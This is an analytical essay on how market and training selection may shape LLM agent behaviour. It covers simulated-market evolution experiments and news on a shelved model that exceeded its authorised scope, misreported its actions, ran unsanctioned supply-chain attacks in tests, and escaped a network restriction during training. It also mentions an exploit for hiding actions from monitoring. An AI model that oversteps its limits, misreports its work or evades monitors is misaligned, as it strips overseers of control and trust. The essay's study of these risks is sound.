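Selecting for one trait may accidentally change another. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using populations of 20 agents. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, they had to solve a problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

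Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 unit for every token they wrote and nothing for mistakes. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters' program removed the agent, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt for a new agent. In a third condition, the program replaced two randomly chosen agents per round, regardless of performance. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

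| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The charge for tokens made agents brief. An agent writing 309 tokens per answer loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round, while one writing 160 lasts until the seventeenth. The charge also made the agents nearly useless, although the market paid no more for wrong answers than for right ones. Working through a problem takes tokens, and accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. By the end, typical prompts described the agent as "a silent calculator" and included an instruction to show no reasoning. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

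The random condition is a useful check because rewriting a prompt can change behaviour without any selection. Accuracy also rose in that condition, though this could be due to chance. Against that baseline, selection accounts for the higher accuracy in both markets and the shorter answers in the second, but not clearly for the longer answers in the first.

Option-seeking could spread in the same accidental way if agents that sought options also tended to succeed on long tasks, or disappear if they tended to waste tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure option-seeking. The network never changed, so their agents inherited only written instructions. The agents also had no memory, feedback or information about the risk of bankruptcy, so they could not plan for survival. Experimenters could study option-seeking by letting agents buy access to extra tools, selecting for profit while the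 tools are useful, and then testing the final population with useless tools.

Results may also depend heavily on the model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game about giving to others. The top half survived each of ten generations and passed advice to newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5. The study had no condition without selection, so the advice may have caused some of the change.

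Other simulations include birth and death but provide less evidence about how goals are selected. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents forage for energy and can reproduce once they have 150 units. When resources were plentiful, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps and very few agents died, so there was little selection by survival. Most agents reproduced when they had close to 150 units, while some saved more first. Agents that need energy to live have an obvious reason to save it, so this behaviour is weak evidence of option-seeking.

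*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a world where eight agents can propose reproduction and eight others accept or refuse. Offspring inherit a slightly altered average of their parents' attributes, but an unmodified language model makes every decision. Selection can therefore improve the agents' attributes without changing the model's values. In the simulation in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents have different moral types, some of which die out. It starts with eight agents and lasts 80 steps, so luck could easily decide which types survive.

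### Models that developers withheld and released

The clearest case of selection against unsanctioned behaviour came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope or accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

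The details fit the trade-off that Müller and colleagues describe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before a task was complete, but sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Training had apparently made the model more persistent and worse at respecting limits, and OpenAI then cancelled its launch. OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, so the decision kept this version off the market but did not necessarily prevent the release of later ones.

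An earlier model with similar faults, GPT-6 Astra, did reach customers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have realised that the targets were simulated. Still, across these three models, unsanctioned action increased with each newer one. Astra sometimes recognised that an action was outside its limits and went ahead because it considered the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. These excuses for breaking a rule are not evidence that the model wanted access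 for its own sake.

OpenAI also paused its most advanced training after an agent in training got around a network restriction on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that agents searched for ways out of the restricted environments, and that training resumed on 1 October after OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found.

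A pause does not by itself select one kind of model over another. But if agents earn reward in training by escaping their limits, training will strengthen the tendency to escape. Blocking the escape routes removes that reward, though any escapes OpenAI fails to notice could still earn it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this.

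There is also evidence of competitive pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under such a policy, a developer is least likely to pause when its competitors are closest. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and sold it for complex professional work with many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the new model, has a section on "Blocker Deception", so the company was still looking for deceptive behaviour.

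Customers can also keep a model in use because they like it. Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI tried to replace it, and the company temporarily restored it for paying subscribers. Hendrycks had predicted that models would last longer if people were reluctant to switch them off. Users' attachment was enough to bring GPT-4o back, so we don't need to suppose that it wanted to survive.

### Persistence and the price of useless options

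Customers who buy an agent for a long job want it to keep going when something goes wrong. This selects for autonomy and persistence, and for finding another route when the first is blocked. An agent can have all these qualities and still care only about the job, in which case it will stop gathering access once the job no longer requires it. The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra describe a model exceeding its authority during its tasks, but not collecting access it had no use for. The agents in the Hugging Face incident apparently also exceeded their authority, in their case to satisfy a scorer.

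Competition on price should discourage such collecting. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens. Suppose one agent writes 50,000 tokens on a job, and another writes 5,000 more because it also explores accounts and files that the job doesn't require. The second agent costs 20 cents, or 10%, more per job for the same result. A customer with a million jobs would pay an extra $200,000.

The same pressure could favour overstepping when it helps get the job done. Asking for permission takes tokens, and waiting for an answer takes time, so an agent that skips both will look cheaper and faster unless somebody checks what it did. As with the arithmetic agents, customers could get less of something they value because they pay only for something else.

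Competition on price does little to stop models from keeping options that cost almost nothing, such as access to an account or a saved password. Like a drive that causes no loss in training, a preference for spare access could survive many rounds of selection if nobody looked for it, although this selection would not make it more common. Developers could test for such a drive by offering successive models free access that no job will require. If newer models kept it more often, even when asked to give it up, that would be some evidence that the drive was growing.
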